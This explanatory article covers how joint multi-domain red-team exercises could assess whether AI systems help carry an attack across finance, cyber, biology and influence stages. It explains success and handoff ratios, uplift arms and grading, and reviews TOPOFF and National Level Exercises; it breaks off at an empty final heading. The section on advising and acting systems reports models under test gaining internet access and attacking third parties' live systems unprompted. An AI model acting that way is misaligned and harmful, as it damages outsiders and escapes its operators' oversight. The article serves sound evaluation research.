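# Joint multi-domain scenarios and red-team exercises for assessing AI systems

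## What a joint multi-domain exercise is and what it is for

A joint multi-domain exercise is a planned event in which specialists from several fields work through one attack that crosses all of their fields. A domain is a risk area with its own specialists and tests, such as biology, cyber intrusion, finance or influence (the deliberate spread of false or misleading claims). Armed forces, emergency agencies and financial authorities hold similar exercises to practise how they would cope. A newer possible use is testing AI systems. An exercise could show whether an AI system helps an attacker connect one domain to another, or makes the connection by itself. The tests that developers normally run do not address this.

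### Why tests stop at the edge of a domain

Developers have sound reasons for testing one domain at a time. A hard virology test, for example, has to be written by virologists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a well-known one, SecureBio's VCT, whose 322 questions about laboratory work came from doctoral-level virologists. Those virologists would have been poorly qualified to mark Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

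Company rules and research agendas follow the same lines. By April 2026, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies, which state what a company will do if a model proves dangerous. Zhang reports that nearly all of these policies set triggers for offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts cyber misuse under one heading and biological and chemical security under another.

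Cyber specialists already break attacks into stages. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into seven, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions inside the network, and defenders try to stop the attacker at one of these stages. More generally, an attack chain is the ordered series of stages an attacker must complete to cause a given harm, whichever domains they fall in. A handoff is the point where the output of a stage in one domain becomes the input of a stage in another. Each handoff involves integration steps, which are pieces of work that belong to no single domain, such as putting the stages in order or translating one specialist's result into terms the next can use.

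A domain test skips the integration steps because its questions come with everything needed to answer them. In a real plot, someone would have to prepare those questions, and the test doesn't measure whether a model could do that work. A model could therefore score below the danger threshold in biology, cyber and fraud and still give a group what it most lacked, which may be the ability to brief each specialist on what the last one produced.

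One reasonable reply to this worry is that integration looks much like ordinary project management, and a group competent enough to complete hard technical stages can probably manage it without help. If so, the domain tests already cover the part that matters. Separate tests might even overstate the risk, since a model with alarming scores in every domain may fail when it has to carry a result from one domain to another. Scores from separate tests cannot settle these empirical claims. Records of past attacks don't help much either. As Zhang points out, the standard catalogues of attacker behaviour describe what attackers have already done, so they are poorly suited to harms that nobody has yet attempted.

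### A four-stage example

An invented example helps explain these terms. A group wants to damage a company, and its plan has four stages. The biological stage is a stand-in, in which the group must plan harmless laboratory work that involves no dangerous organism or method.

| Stage | Domain | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise money | Finance | A budget |
| 2. Enter the company's network | Cyber | Files on the company's laboratory equipment |
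| 3. Plan a harmless laboratory task | Biology (stand-in) | A date and a place |
| 4. Spread a false rumour about the company | Influence | Nothing: the chain ends here |

One integration step is the handoff between the network and the laboratory. The people who entered the network have a folder of files in whatever format the company used. The person planning the laboratory task needs to know which machines are free on which day, so somebody has to find the right file, notice that it is out of date and turn it into a timetable. Neither a cyber test nor a biology test would include that job. Another integration step arises if the budget is too small and someone must decide whether to raise more money or change the plan.

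An end-to-end run is an attempt at the whole chain in which each stage starts from whatever the previous stage produced, however messy, and the organisers don't supply a tidier substitute. The red team is the people or software playing the attacker. A combined red team has specialists from different domains working together on the same scenario. In free play, the red team chooses its own actions and there is no scripted outcome.

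Organisers want such an exercise to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Most of the difficulty lies in defining those other tools. Zhang cites a trial of March 2026 in which novices with access to several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search. That figure would have been different with other participants or another set of tools for comparison.

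For this reason Zhang wants evaluators to describe their imagined attacker before they begin, covering technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Current policies vary in how fully they do this. One developer, Magic, specifies a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power, while some other policies offer little more than the word "terrorists". A group with a four-stage plan is even harder to describe, because its members may know a great deal about fraud and nothing about laboratories, so a single entry for prior knowledge is not enough.

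### The emergency planners' ladder

Much of the vocabulary for running these exercises comes from emergency planning. The standard US manual is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA distinguishes discussion-based exercises, in which participants talk through plans and policies, from operations-based exercises, in which they respond in real time. It advises organisations to run increasingly demanding exercises over several years, each building on the last.

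The seminar is the most basic type, and its participants mostly listen to presentations. A workshop asks them to produce something, usually a plan or a procedure. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario in stages and participants say what they would do, on the understanding that wrong answers won't be held against them. A game adds rules and often has two or more teams. Among operational exercises, a drill checks a single function. A functional exercise puts staff at their real posts under realistic time pressure, though the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, organisations deploy real people and equipment to respond to a simulated event. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from a training course, describes this type as needing the most support.

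The glossary of HSEEP, FEMA's exercise doctrine, has no entry for a red team because the doctrine has to cover chemical spills and epidemics as well as attacks, and a chemical spill doesn't adapt to the response. Players encounter the hazard as a schedule of events. Of FEMA's exercise types, the game is closest to a real contest, because its designers may let the consequences of each move depend on what the players do.

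In exercises with an opponent, a red team plays the opponent and a blue team defends. The control cell, also called the white cell, runs the event, releases information and rules on outcomes. A response cell, which FEMA calls the simulation cell, stands in for organisations that are not taking part. For example, if players phone a hospital that is not participating, a member of this cell answers as the hospital.

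Control staff steer play with injects, pieces of scripted news or evidence that they give to participants at set moments. They keep these on a master list, next to the actions they expect from the players. If the players do not take an expected action, control staff can release a contingency inject to give them another chance to reach the exercise's objectives. Evaluators watch throughout, then write an after-action report on what the exercise found and what needs correcting, with an improvement plan that assigns each correction to somebody and gives it a deadline.

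### Assuming the attack or testing it

Nearly all of that machinery serves defenders. A response exercise starts from a successful attack and tests how defenders and officials cope with it, whereas a capability assessment is meant to establish whether the attack works and what the AI system added.

Suppose officials built a response exercise on the four-stage plan. The control cell would tell participants, through injects, that the money had been raised and the network was open. The after-action report might show that the company's security staff never called the laboratory, which would be useful to know. It would provide no evidence on whether a group with a chatbot could have got that far, because the organisers had written that success into the script.

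Contingency injects are good practice in a response exercise, because the master list is there to ensure, in the words of HSEEP, that "necessary events happen so that all objectives are met". In a capability assessment, the same help spoils the measurement. If the red team cannot turn the company's files into a timetable and a controller gives them one, the result omits the failure at the handoff, which the assessment should have reported. Organisers may still have reason to step in, since a team stuck at the network provides no evidence about the laboratory or the rumour. They then have to log the help, and they can no longer call the attempt an end-to-end run.

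The two kinds of exercise can look identical on paper, with the same attackers and the same sequence of disasters. People can therefore easily cite a tabletop exercise about an AI-assisted attack as evidence that the attack is feasible, even though participants had to assume it was feasible in order to take part. Response exercises are still relevant to risk because the harm from a successful attack depends on how well people respond.

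A successful run in a capability assessment shows that the chain is possible under the conditions of the exercise, but a failed run may only mean that the red team ran out of time. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Systems that advise and systems that act

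An AI system can take part in an attack as an adviser, which answers questions while people do the work, or as an agent, which receives a goal and tools and carries out the steps itself. Bengio and colleagues say agents differ from earlier generative models in that "they can act", directly affecting the systems they connect to.

When the AI system acts as an adviser, the natural measure is uplift, which compares how well similar people carry out the plan with and without the system. That comparison may not work for an agent, because there may be no person whose performance could improve. Organisers have to record how far the agent gets, with which tools and permissions, and how often a human has to step in to help. They also need a safe place to run it, which for the network stage means a cyber range, an isolated copy of a computer network where an attack does no damage.

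An agent may also make a connection that nobody requested. In a letter to Meta about its own incident and those of its competitors, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that models under test had gained internet access and attacked third parties' live systems "without specific tasking direction". Her account is second-hand, and Meta's findings were still preliminary. These were all cyber attacks, so they do not prove that a model will cross from one domain to another unprompted. They still matter for assessment design, because a human specialist ordered to enter the company's network will normally stop there, while an agent may not. Organisers therefore need a record of what an agent does between and after the assigned stages, since scoring only those stages would miss the behaviour the senator describes.

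### What one developer has put in writing

In the February 2025 version of its published framework, Meta committed to holding workshops with experts, including some from outside the company, to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new "threat scenarios", and to designing tests for any they found. Each scenario was to describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" to a catastrophic outcome. If a model cannot supply an essential part, that part remains a barrier, and nobody needs to test the rest. This reasoning holds only if the experts picked the right part and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere, from a hired specialist or another model. If the hardest part of a plan is a handoff between stages, a test of one stage would miss it.

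In April 2026 Meta replaced this text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous". The new framework keeps the workshops, but the scenarios now "endeavor to simulate and measure the end-to-end pathways toward an outcome". More models can also trigger an additional threat-modelling exercise. Previously a model had to be able to enable a scenario from end to end, but now it only has to be likely to "substantially contribute" to one. A model that only supplied the links between stages could meet the new criterion but probably not the old one. Meta also loosened its response to the most serious risk level. The 2025 text required a halt to development, at least while the company investigated, but the new framework lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

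After the revision, Meta still lists its outcomes by domain, under cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, with each scenario under one heading. The cyber tests do follow a chain, in which a model that does well enough on simple challenges goes on to attack a network of several machines, from first access to final objective. But no published scenario runs from a network into a laboratory. The nearest is one on large-scale fraud, which combines targeting victims, long deceptive conversations, false accounts and moving money, and so involves finance and something close to influence. Yet Meta's method for testing it is to look for the biggest bottlenecks and write an evaluation for each, which separates the steps again. Meta also does not commit to putting specialists from different domains in the same workshop, where one of them might notice a link.

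Meta is not unusual in this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the frameworks tend to keep to categories fixed in advance, which makes it easy to overlook a link between two categories. The scores measure only written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ.

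Meta withholds the individual steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness against security, so outsiders cannot easily check them. It has a reasonable argument for doing so, because a tested account of how to link the stages of an attack is an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information), even if each stage is common knowledge. Security officials call this the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined, as they are in the work of a combined red team.

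## How to measure whether AI carries an attack from one domain to another

Organisers can measure how often a red team completes each stage separately and how often it completes the whole attack. The gap is a first estimate of how often attacks fail at the handoffs between stages.

### The success ratio

Stand-alone success is the share of attempts at a single stage that succeed when the red team starts from a reference input. Experts prepare this input, which contains what a competent team would have received from the stage before. For the laboratory stage of the four-stage example, it would be a correct, up-to-date timetable of the company's machines. End-to-end success is the share of end-to-end runs, which use no prepared inputs, that reach the final goal. The success ratio compares them:

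success ratio = end-to-end success ÷ product of the stand-alone rates

Suppose the red team's success rates on the separate stages are 0.9 for raising money, 0.7 for entering the network, 0.6 for the laboratory task and 0.8 for the rumour. If the stages were independent and nothing was lost in the handoffs, the whole plan would succeed at a rate equal to their product, 0.30. The red team then attempts 40 end-to-end runs and succeeds in 5, a rate of 0.125. The success ratio, which is the observed rate divided by the predicted rate, is 0.41.

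Five successes in 40 runs give only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 26%. The upper end is below 30%, so organisers who knew the stand-alone rates exactly could conclude that the chain loses something between stages. In practice they have to estimate those rates too. If they ran each stage 40 times, a standard approximation would put the ratio between 0.17 and 1.02, and a ratio of 1 would mean no loss. Running the single stages more often would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of complete successes. With 20 successes in 160 end-to-end runs, the ratio would be between 0.24 and 0.72, but complete runs are more expensive than single-stage runs.

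Even a narrow interval applies only to the scenario the organisers ran. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on the wider population of tasks. Forty runs against one invented company are a poor guide to how the AI would perform against another. The framework also defines success probability for a particular agent and grader, so organisers need to use the same model, tools and graders for both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

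The computing allowance also affects the ratio. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the cap on computing changes how capable an agent appears. If each stage test gets a full allowance but a complete run must split one allowance across four stages, the ratio will fall for reasons unrelated to handoffs.

### Finding the handoff that fails

The success ratio doesn't show where the trouble is. For that, organisers need a measure for each handoff from a stage *i* to a later stage *j*:

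handoff ratio = success at stage *j* from stage *i*'s real output ÷ success at stage *j* from the reference output

Suppose graders stop each of the 40 runs at its first failed stage, with these results:

| Stage | Stand-alone rate | Runs that started it | Runs that passed it | Rate in the chain | Handoff ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise money | 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | none |
| 2. Enter the network | 0.70 | 36 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
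| 3. Plan the laboratory task | 0.60 | 24 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 4. Spread the rumour | 0.80 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The three handoff ratios multiply to the success ratio, 0.41, because the first stage succeeded at its stand-alone rate. Most of the loss occurs between the network and the laboratory, where someone has to turn a folder of old files into a timetable.

However, only 24 runs reached that point, and they were the runs that had gone well so far. To avoid running the whole chain, evaluators can save some of the real folders from stage 2 and give them to fresh teams, while other teams start from the reference timetable. This test misses damage that began earlier, such as a budget that was too small from the start but only causes a problem in the laboratory.

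Handoff ratios are also relevant to an assumption that developers make whenever they rely on separate tests. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every test from a series of prepared starting points. The guarantee they derived holds only if the agent is no more likely to succeed from situations it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. They call this the transport assumption, which the tests do not check.

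A handoff ratio only partly checks the assumption, because the ratio is an average and the guarantee needs the assumption to hold after every possible sequence of events. A ratio below 1 means that the separate tests overstated the danger at that stage. A ratio above 1 means that they understated it and the assumption has failed, which could happen if, for instance, an agent finds its own notes from stage 2 easier to use than an expert's.

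### What breaks the arithmetic

Multiplying the stand-alone rates assumes that stage results are independent. They often aren't, because some teams are better than others. If half the teams pass each of four stages 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the average rate at each stage is 70%. Multiplying those averages gives 24%, but the true end-to-end rate with perfect handoffs is 36%. The success ratio would then be 1.5, so a ratio of 1 in this group would hide a loss at the handoffs.

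Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which one hidden cause determines the outcome of every attempt. If two stages each succeed 10% of the time for the same reason, the whole chain also does, although multiplying the two rates gives 1%. With an AI system, the hidden cause might be whether the model refuses to help. Organisers can reduce this error by multiplying the stages' success rates separately for each team and scenario, then averaging the results.

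Retries change the result even more. An attacker who fails to enter a network still has the money and can try again. Suppose an attacker has ten attempts in total to complete four stages, and each attempt has the same small chance of success. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the four successes must come in a row, and that run can start at any of 7 positions. If the attacker keeps all progress, the four successes can come anywhere among the ten attempts, in 210 possible arrangements. Because each success is unlikely, keeping progress makes the attacker about thirty times as likely to finish.

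Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to a published Google DeepMind test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If failure erases all progress, their assumptions imply, with 97.5% confidence, that the probability of completion is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound holds for only 10 attempts. Organisers therefore have to decide in advance how much progress the red team loses when it fails, and apply that rule in every run.

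They also have to decide how many complete tries to count as one result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which reports 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks, separates the chance of at least one success in several tries from the chance of succeeding every time. For 5 successes in 40 runs, the standard formulas give a 34% chance of at least one success in three tries and about a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all three. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering, leaves out the best-of-three figure because it would reward retrying. That suits engineers, who need the first answer to be right, but an attacker may need only one success. The number of tries should depend on the imagined attacker's time and money. Zhang complains that company policies leave open whether 5 or 100 tries would be realistic.

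Organisers cannot multiply partial-credit scores, because a score of 60% on a laboratory plan does not mean that the plan has a 60% chance of working. Counts of steps completed on a cyber range have the same drawback. *StructureClaw* counts a run as successful only if it passes every required check, and keeps the individual results for diagnosis. The same rule would suit a multi-domain exercise, though it would fail a timetable with one wrong date even if the next team could easily have corrected it.

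A red team may also reach the goal by a route that the organisers did not foresee. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, measured how much this affects predictions of end-to-end success. They gave agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ten multi-step tasks, mostly puzzles that involved running code, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Multiplying the milestone success rates predicted end-to-end success well when a run had to give the right answer at every milestone in order, and the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the predictions were consistently too low.

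The agents in this experiment started each milestone from an agent's earlier successful work rather than an expert's reference input. This left no gap between prepared and real inputs, so the underestimate came from the restriction to one route. The models are old and none of the tasks crossed domains, but the same error could easily occur in the four-stage example. If the company's website listed free laboratory dates, a team could skip the network. That shortcut might cancel out a serious loss at another handoff and leave a success ratio near 1. Graders should therefore record separately whether each run reached the goal and whether it went through the planned stages.

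Help from the control cell is harder to correct for. Højmark and colleagues also tested a method that converts expert help into an estimate of unaided success, but the estimates bore little relation to the true rates. At each step, the expert reads the model's suggestions, starting with the one the model rates most likely, and picks the first useful one. Picking suggestion number *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i*+1)). Even picking the first suggestion halves the estimate, so ten steps without correction give an estimated success rate below one in a thousand.

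Without a reliable conversion, organisers should count a rescued run as an end-to-end failure at the moment of rescue, and use anything that happens afterwards only as evidence about individual stages. Leaving rescued runs out of the total would inflate the red team's success rate, for example from 5 in 40 to 5 in 32 if eight were dropped.

### Separating capability from uplift

The success ratio measures what one red team can do, but that team might have done just as well without AI. To measure uplift, organisers need several arms, groups that attempt the same scenario under different conditions. The results below are invented, and the last row assumes that the red team in the running example was an AI agent working without people.

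| Arm | Conditions | Successes in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Search engines and other ordinary tools | 4 |
| People with AI | AI available throughout | 12 |
| People with AI confined to single stages | AI available inside each stage but not at handoffs | 7 |
| AI alone | No human help | 5 |

Overall uplift, the difference between people with AI and people alone, is 20 percentage points. The confined arm shows that 7.5 of those points come from AI help inside the stages and the other 12.5 from letting people use AI at the handoffs. If integration is ordinary project management that competent groups can do unaided, the handoff figure should be close to zero.

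The handoff difference is also the hardest to detect. With 40 runs per arm, the approximate 95% interval is 3 to 37 points for overall uplift and −6 to 31 points for the handoff difference, so only the interval for overall uplift excludes zero.

The AI-alone arm measures capability, but comparing it with the other arms is still useful. The agent in this table succeeds less often than people with AI, but it may be the greater worry if somebody can run thousands of copies of it.

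Confining AI to single stages is difficult to enforce. Someone using a chatbot to search the company's files can also ask it to make a timetable. Organisers would need a written rule on where each stage ends, separate accounts with no shared memory, and logs to check that people followed the rule. AI will still give some help with handoffs, because tidy files written by a model in one stage make the next stage easier. Organisers could also allow AI in only one stage at a time, which shows how much help at that stage changes the final outcome.

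Organisers should assign people to arms at random within a single exercise. Borrowing a people-alone result from another exercise is risky. Zhang reports that RAND researchers studying biology evaluations found that even small differences in participants' expertise and resources can have large and unexpected effects on performance. The problem is worse with a combined red team, because the arms have to match in every domain and one unusually good hacker could produce the whole apparent effect.

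### Recording and grading a handoff

Organisers need to know more about a handoff than whether each stage passed or failed. They should record the time between the end of one stage and the first useful work on the next, because a plan that succeeds after a three-week delay might fail against a real deadline. They should also log the questions the receiving specialist had to ask and every intervention by an outside expert, including what the expert said or did. An AI agent's logs already contain much of this, but human teams need an observer to record it.

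Errors that pass from one stage to the next are easier to miss. A file with the wrong year may satisfy the network specialist and cause no trouble until the laboratory date has passed. Graders should trace such an error back to the stage where it began, or they will blame the wrong handoff. They should also look for unwanted side effects. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, an agent fails if it makes incorrect changes to a database alongside the required ones. The equivalent here would be a network team that delivers the right file but accidentally alerts the company.

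Organisers need to write the scoring rubric before the first run. For the timetable, the criteria might be whether the machines are right, the dates are current and the author has marked any gaps. Specialists from the receiving domain should help write the rubric, because the people who produced a document are poor judges of whether somebody else can use it. Grading should also be blind, so that graders don't know which arm an output came from. AI-written text can be easy to recognise, so someone else may have to copy every answer into a standard form before grading.

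At least two people should grade each output independently. The simplest check is how often they agree, but this figure can mislead when nearly everything fails. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 34 of 40 timetables, or 85%. If each passes 24 timetables, they would agree on 52% by chance, and kappa is 0.69, which is reasonably good. If each passes only 4, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.17. In that case they agree mainly on obvious failures and disagree on six of the seven timetables that at least one of them passed. These possible successes matter most in a risk assessment.

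Language models can grade far more runs than people can, but grading more runs reduces only random error, not the grader's bias. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows this formally. In the running example, suppose a lenient grader had added 0.1 to every stand-alone rate. The correct rates would multiply to 0.17 instead of 0.30, and the success ratio would be 0.74 instead of 0.41. Most of the apparent loss at the handoffs would have come from the grading. Human experts should therefore grade a sample of the same outputs, including some that the grading model passed.

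### Where published analyses find the bottlenecks

Running every stage many times is slow, so evaluators often try to identify the most important stages first. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for Google DeepMind. The researchers chose seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts then estimated the resources that a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase of thirteen historical attacks without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

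Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) and reconnaissance were very common bottlenecks. Where they were bottlenecks, weaponisation took about 36% of the resources on average and reconnaissance about 19%. Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges to match the bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that newer systems have long overtaken, solved 11 of them, including 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that cyber evaluations focused too much on exploitation and neglected phases such as reconnaissance and evasion.

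This is a sensible way to choose stages for testing, but it would probably miss a difficult handoff. The experts were told what the attacker did and achieved in every phase, so they in effect estimated each phase from a reference input. They also imagined a single specialist, who would never need to brief a colleague from another field. Cost also doesn't show how likely a step is to succeed, since a phase that takes a third of the budget can nearly always work and an afternoon's conversation between two specialists can make the plan fail.

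Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate probabilities directly. Their group, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using the tactics listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Total risk depends on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the chance of success is a product:

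P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and that the AI system has benchmark score B. The model allows for alternative methods within a step. If an attacker can try two independent methods that each work half the time, the step succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general procedure, in which analysts first estimate the risk without AI and then ask experts how AI would change each number.

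In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. The steps that contributed most to attackers' success were gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. A more detailed breakdown added moving through the network and gaining extra privileges, but the pattern varied greatly between scenarios. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and language models playing experts supplied the uplift estimates for the others. Where both groups made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

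The researchers' choice of evidence is another limitation when assessing an attack that crosses domains. Every estimate depends on one of two hacking benchmarks, even for steps that rely on deceiving people, because the researchers had no suitable test of social engineering. Adding a laboratory stage would require extrapolating much further.

Their formula allows for handoffs, since each step depends on the success of the one before. An expert who expects the stolen files to be messy can lower the estimate for the laboratory step. But another expert might give the same low estimate because the laboratory work itself is hard, and readers of the model couldn't tell which reason applied. Modellers could fix this by making each handoff a separate step with its own probability. Organisers could then compare that probability with the handoff ratios from actual runs.

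## National and joint military exercises with several attacks at once

Since the 1990s, the US government has practiced responding to simultaneous attacks. The nearest civilian precedent for a joint multi-domain exercise is TOPOFF (Top Officials), a series of four full-scale exercises between 2000 and 2007. Congress asked for the first one because agency heads rarely took part in terrorism exercises. In each exercise, officials and emergency crews in two or more places responded to simulated attacks with biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

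### TOPOFF 2000

The first exercise, in May 2000, was unannounced, and only a few "trusted agents" in the agencies helped plan it. The scenario began with a release of pneumonic plague in Denver. Three days later, as the first patients reached hospital, a van exploded at the port in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and spread mustard gas. More than 6,500 people took part.

Many of the problems described in the National Response Team's *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) arose when one agency needed something from another. (The team is a group of 16 federal agencies that coordinates planning for oil and chemical spills.) For example, the Coast Guard asked the Defense Department for a Marine unit that specialises in chemical and biological incidents. The president then declared an emergency, which put FEMA in charge of requests, and the Defense Department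 refused the Coast Guard's request because it had not come through FEMA. The unit's deployment was delayed by almost 24 hours. Specialist groups also cordoned off their work areas to keep others out. Agencies offered conflicting models and advice, and nobody was assigned to reconcile them for the commander at the scene.

These handoff failures happened among the defenders. An attacker's team could fail in similar ways, but the exercise had no such team to observe.

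The planners had wanted a third attack, with radiological bombs around Washington, to see whether the country could respond to it while already dealing with the other two. Late in the planning, senior managers split it off into a separate exercise. The National Response Team thought the split weakened the play and made it more artificial. State and local agencies took part in the Washington exercise for only part of a day.

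### TOPOFF 2

The second exercise ran from 12 to 16 May 2003 and involved about 8,500 responders and officials from the United States and Canada. In the scenario, a fictitious foreign terrorist group set off a radiological bomb, which scatters radioactive material, in Seattle and released plague at several places around Chicago. The organisers also included a cyberattack, threats against other cities and a period of simulated intelligence activity before the attacks.

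This time the organisers told participants the scenario beforehand, in a series of increasingly demanding seminars. The organisers wanted them to learn as much as possible and get to know their counterparts in other agencies. According to the *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report* (2003), participants at all levels found this very valuable.

TOPOFF 2 comes closer than the other TOPOFF exercises to the four-stage example because a single group was behind a bomb, a disease and a cyberattack. However, the public summary doesn't indicate that any of the attacks depended on another. The group could have released the plague in Chicago whether or not the bomb in Seattle went off. The summary mentions the cyberattack only once, in its introduction, and none of its seven main topics concerns that attack.

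Coordination is the largest of those topics. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), then about ten weeks old, raised the national terrorism alert to red for the first time, in an exercise or in reality. Seattle and the surrounding county had already raised their own alert levels, and other places were unsure which level applied to them. Many agencies also didn't know what a red alert required others to do.

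In the Chicago area, 64 hospitals took part, and calls overwhelmed the telephones in at least one location, where three amateur radio operators had to keep communications going. Staff often copied information by hand onto a form and faxed it to a collection point, where someone tallied it by hand on another form before entering it into a computer. Some faxes were hard to read. Each copying step could introduce an error that the next person could not see, as with the out-of-date file in the four-stage example.

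Conflicting data also caused trouble in Seattle, where federal, state and local teams sent their radiation measurements to different places for analysis. As a result, senior officials did not get timely and consistent information. Many of these officials also misunderstood plume models, which predict where the wind will carry radioactive material. These models are useful in the first hours but lose their value once crews have measured the contamination on the ground. In Illinois, different authorities told the public different things about who needed antibiotics and where the plague had been released.

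The exercise also revealed a legal gap in the response to biological attacks. Illinois asked for a major disaster declaration, which would have brought the most federal help. It received only an emergency declaration, because the Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief, does not specifically mention biological disasters. The health secretary had separately declared a public health emergency under another law, and officials were then unsure whether the health department or DHS had the authority to send certain supplies.

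Two artificial conditions limit these results. Many of the responders in Seattle already knew that the bomb was radiological, which they would have had to find out in a real explosion. The incident commander still took the precautions that an unknown hazard requires, so the crews' orders did not match what they knew. In Chicago, the exercise ended when far fewer than half of the infected people had come to the attention of the medical system. The hospitals were already short of staff and isolation rooms, and the exercise could not show how they would have coped with the rest.

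### TOPOFF 3 and 4

TOPOFF 3, in April 2005, combined simulated plague in New Jersey with simulated mustard gas and an explosion in Connecticut. It had more than 10,000 participants. Its organisers also held a cyber exercise, but as a separate event in the two-year cycle.

The main novelty was the opponent, the "Universal Adversary", a detailed set of data on an invented terrorist network. The data included photographs and driving licence numbers, and intelligence analysts could study it for 30 days before the attacks. The DHS Office of Inspector General, in *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005), calls the adversary "realistic and adaptive". However, the organisers deliberately played down prevention. Analysts identified acts that could have been prevented, but the full-scale exercise still began on schedule with its attacks in place. Because the attacks had to happen, the adversary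 could adapt only in small ways.

Planners also adjusted the scenario to suit the participants. By law, the Defense Department could step in only after state resources were exhausted, and state officials told the inspector general that the simulated attacks would not have exhausted them. The department took part anyway because the organisers wanted to practise working with it. Federal help also arrived too early, including a mobile hospital with 10,000 beds that New Jersey had not requested and was not prepared to use.

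TOPOFF 4, in October 2007, simulated attacks with only one type of weapon, radiological bombs, in Oregon, Arizona and Guam. The Department of Homeland Security's *Top Officials 4 (TOPOFF 4) After Action Quick Look Report* (2007) records that decision-makers again had difficulty interpreting plume models and that the meaning of the alert levels was still unclear.

### The National Level Exercises

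In 2009 the series became the National Level Exercises (NLEs), which FEMA runs every two years. They alternate between natural disasters and attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). The 2020 exercise was to focus on cybersecurity, but FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19.

NLE 2024 combined the two types. In its scenario, a large hurricane damaged Honolulu's harbour, and cyberattacks in Guam made the resulting supply problems worse. This compounding harm is a harder test for responders than two unrelated emergencies, although the hurricane and cyberattacks were not part of a coordinated attack.

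NLE 2026 is closer to an attack chain. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps bring about cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. The exercise focuses on managing the consequences, and its objectives include sharing information, managing resources and informing the public during a cyber incident. It began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. Participants include Colorado, FEMA's regional office, other federal agencies and the trade association for investor-owned electricity companies.

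The premise of NLE 2026 includes a handoff between domains, from a computer intrusion to physical damage. The same is true of every exercise in this line back to 2000. The scenario writers decided which attacks would happen together, and nobody tested whether a real group could have organised them.

### How the lessons were lost

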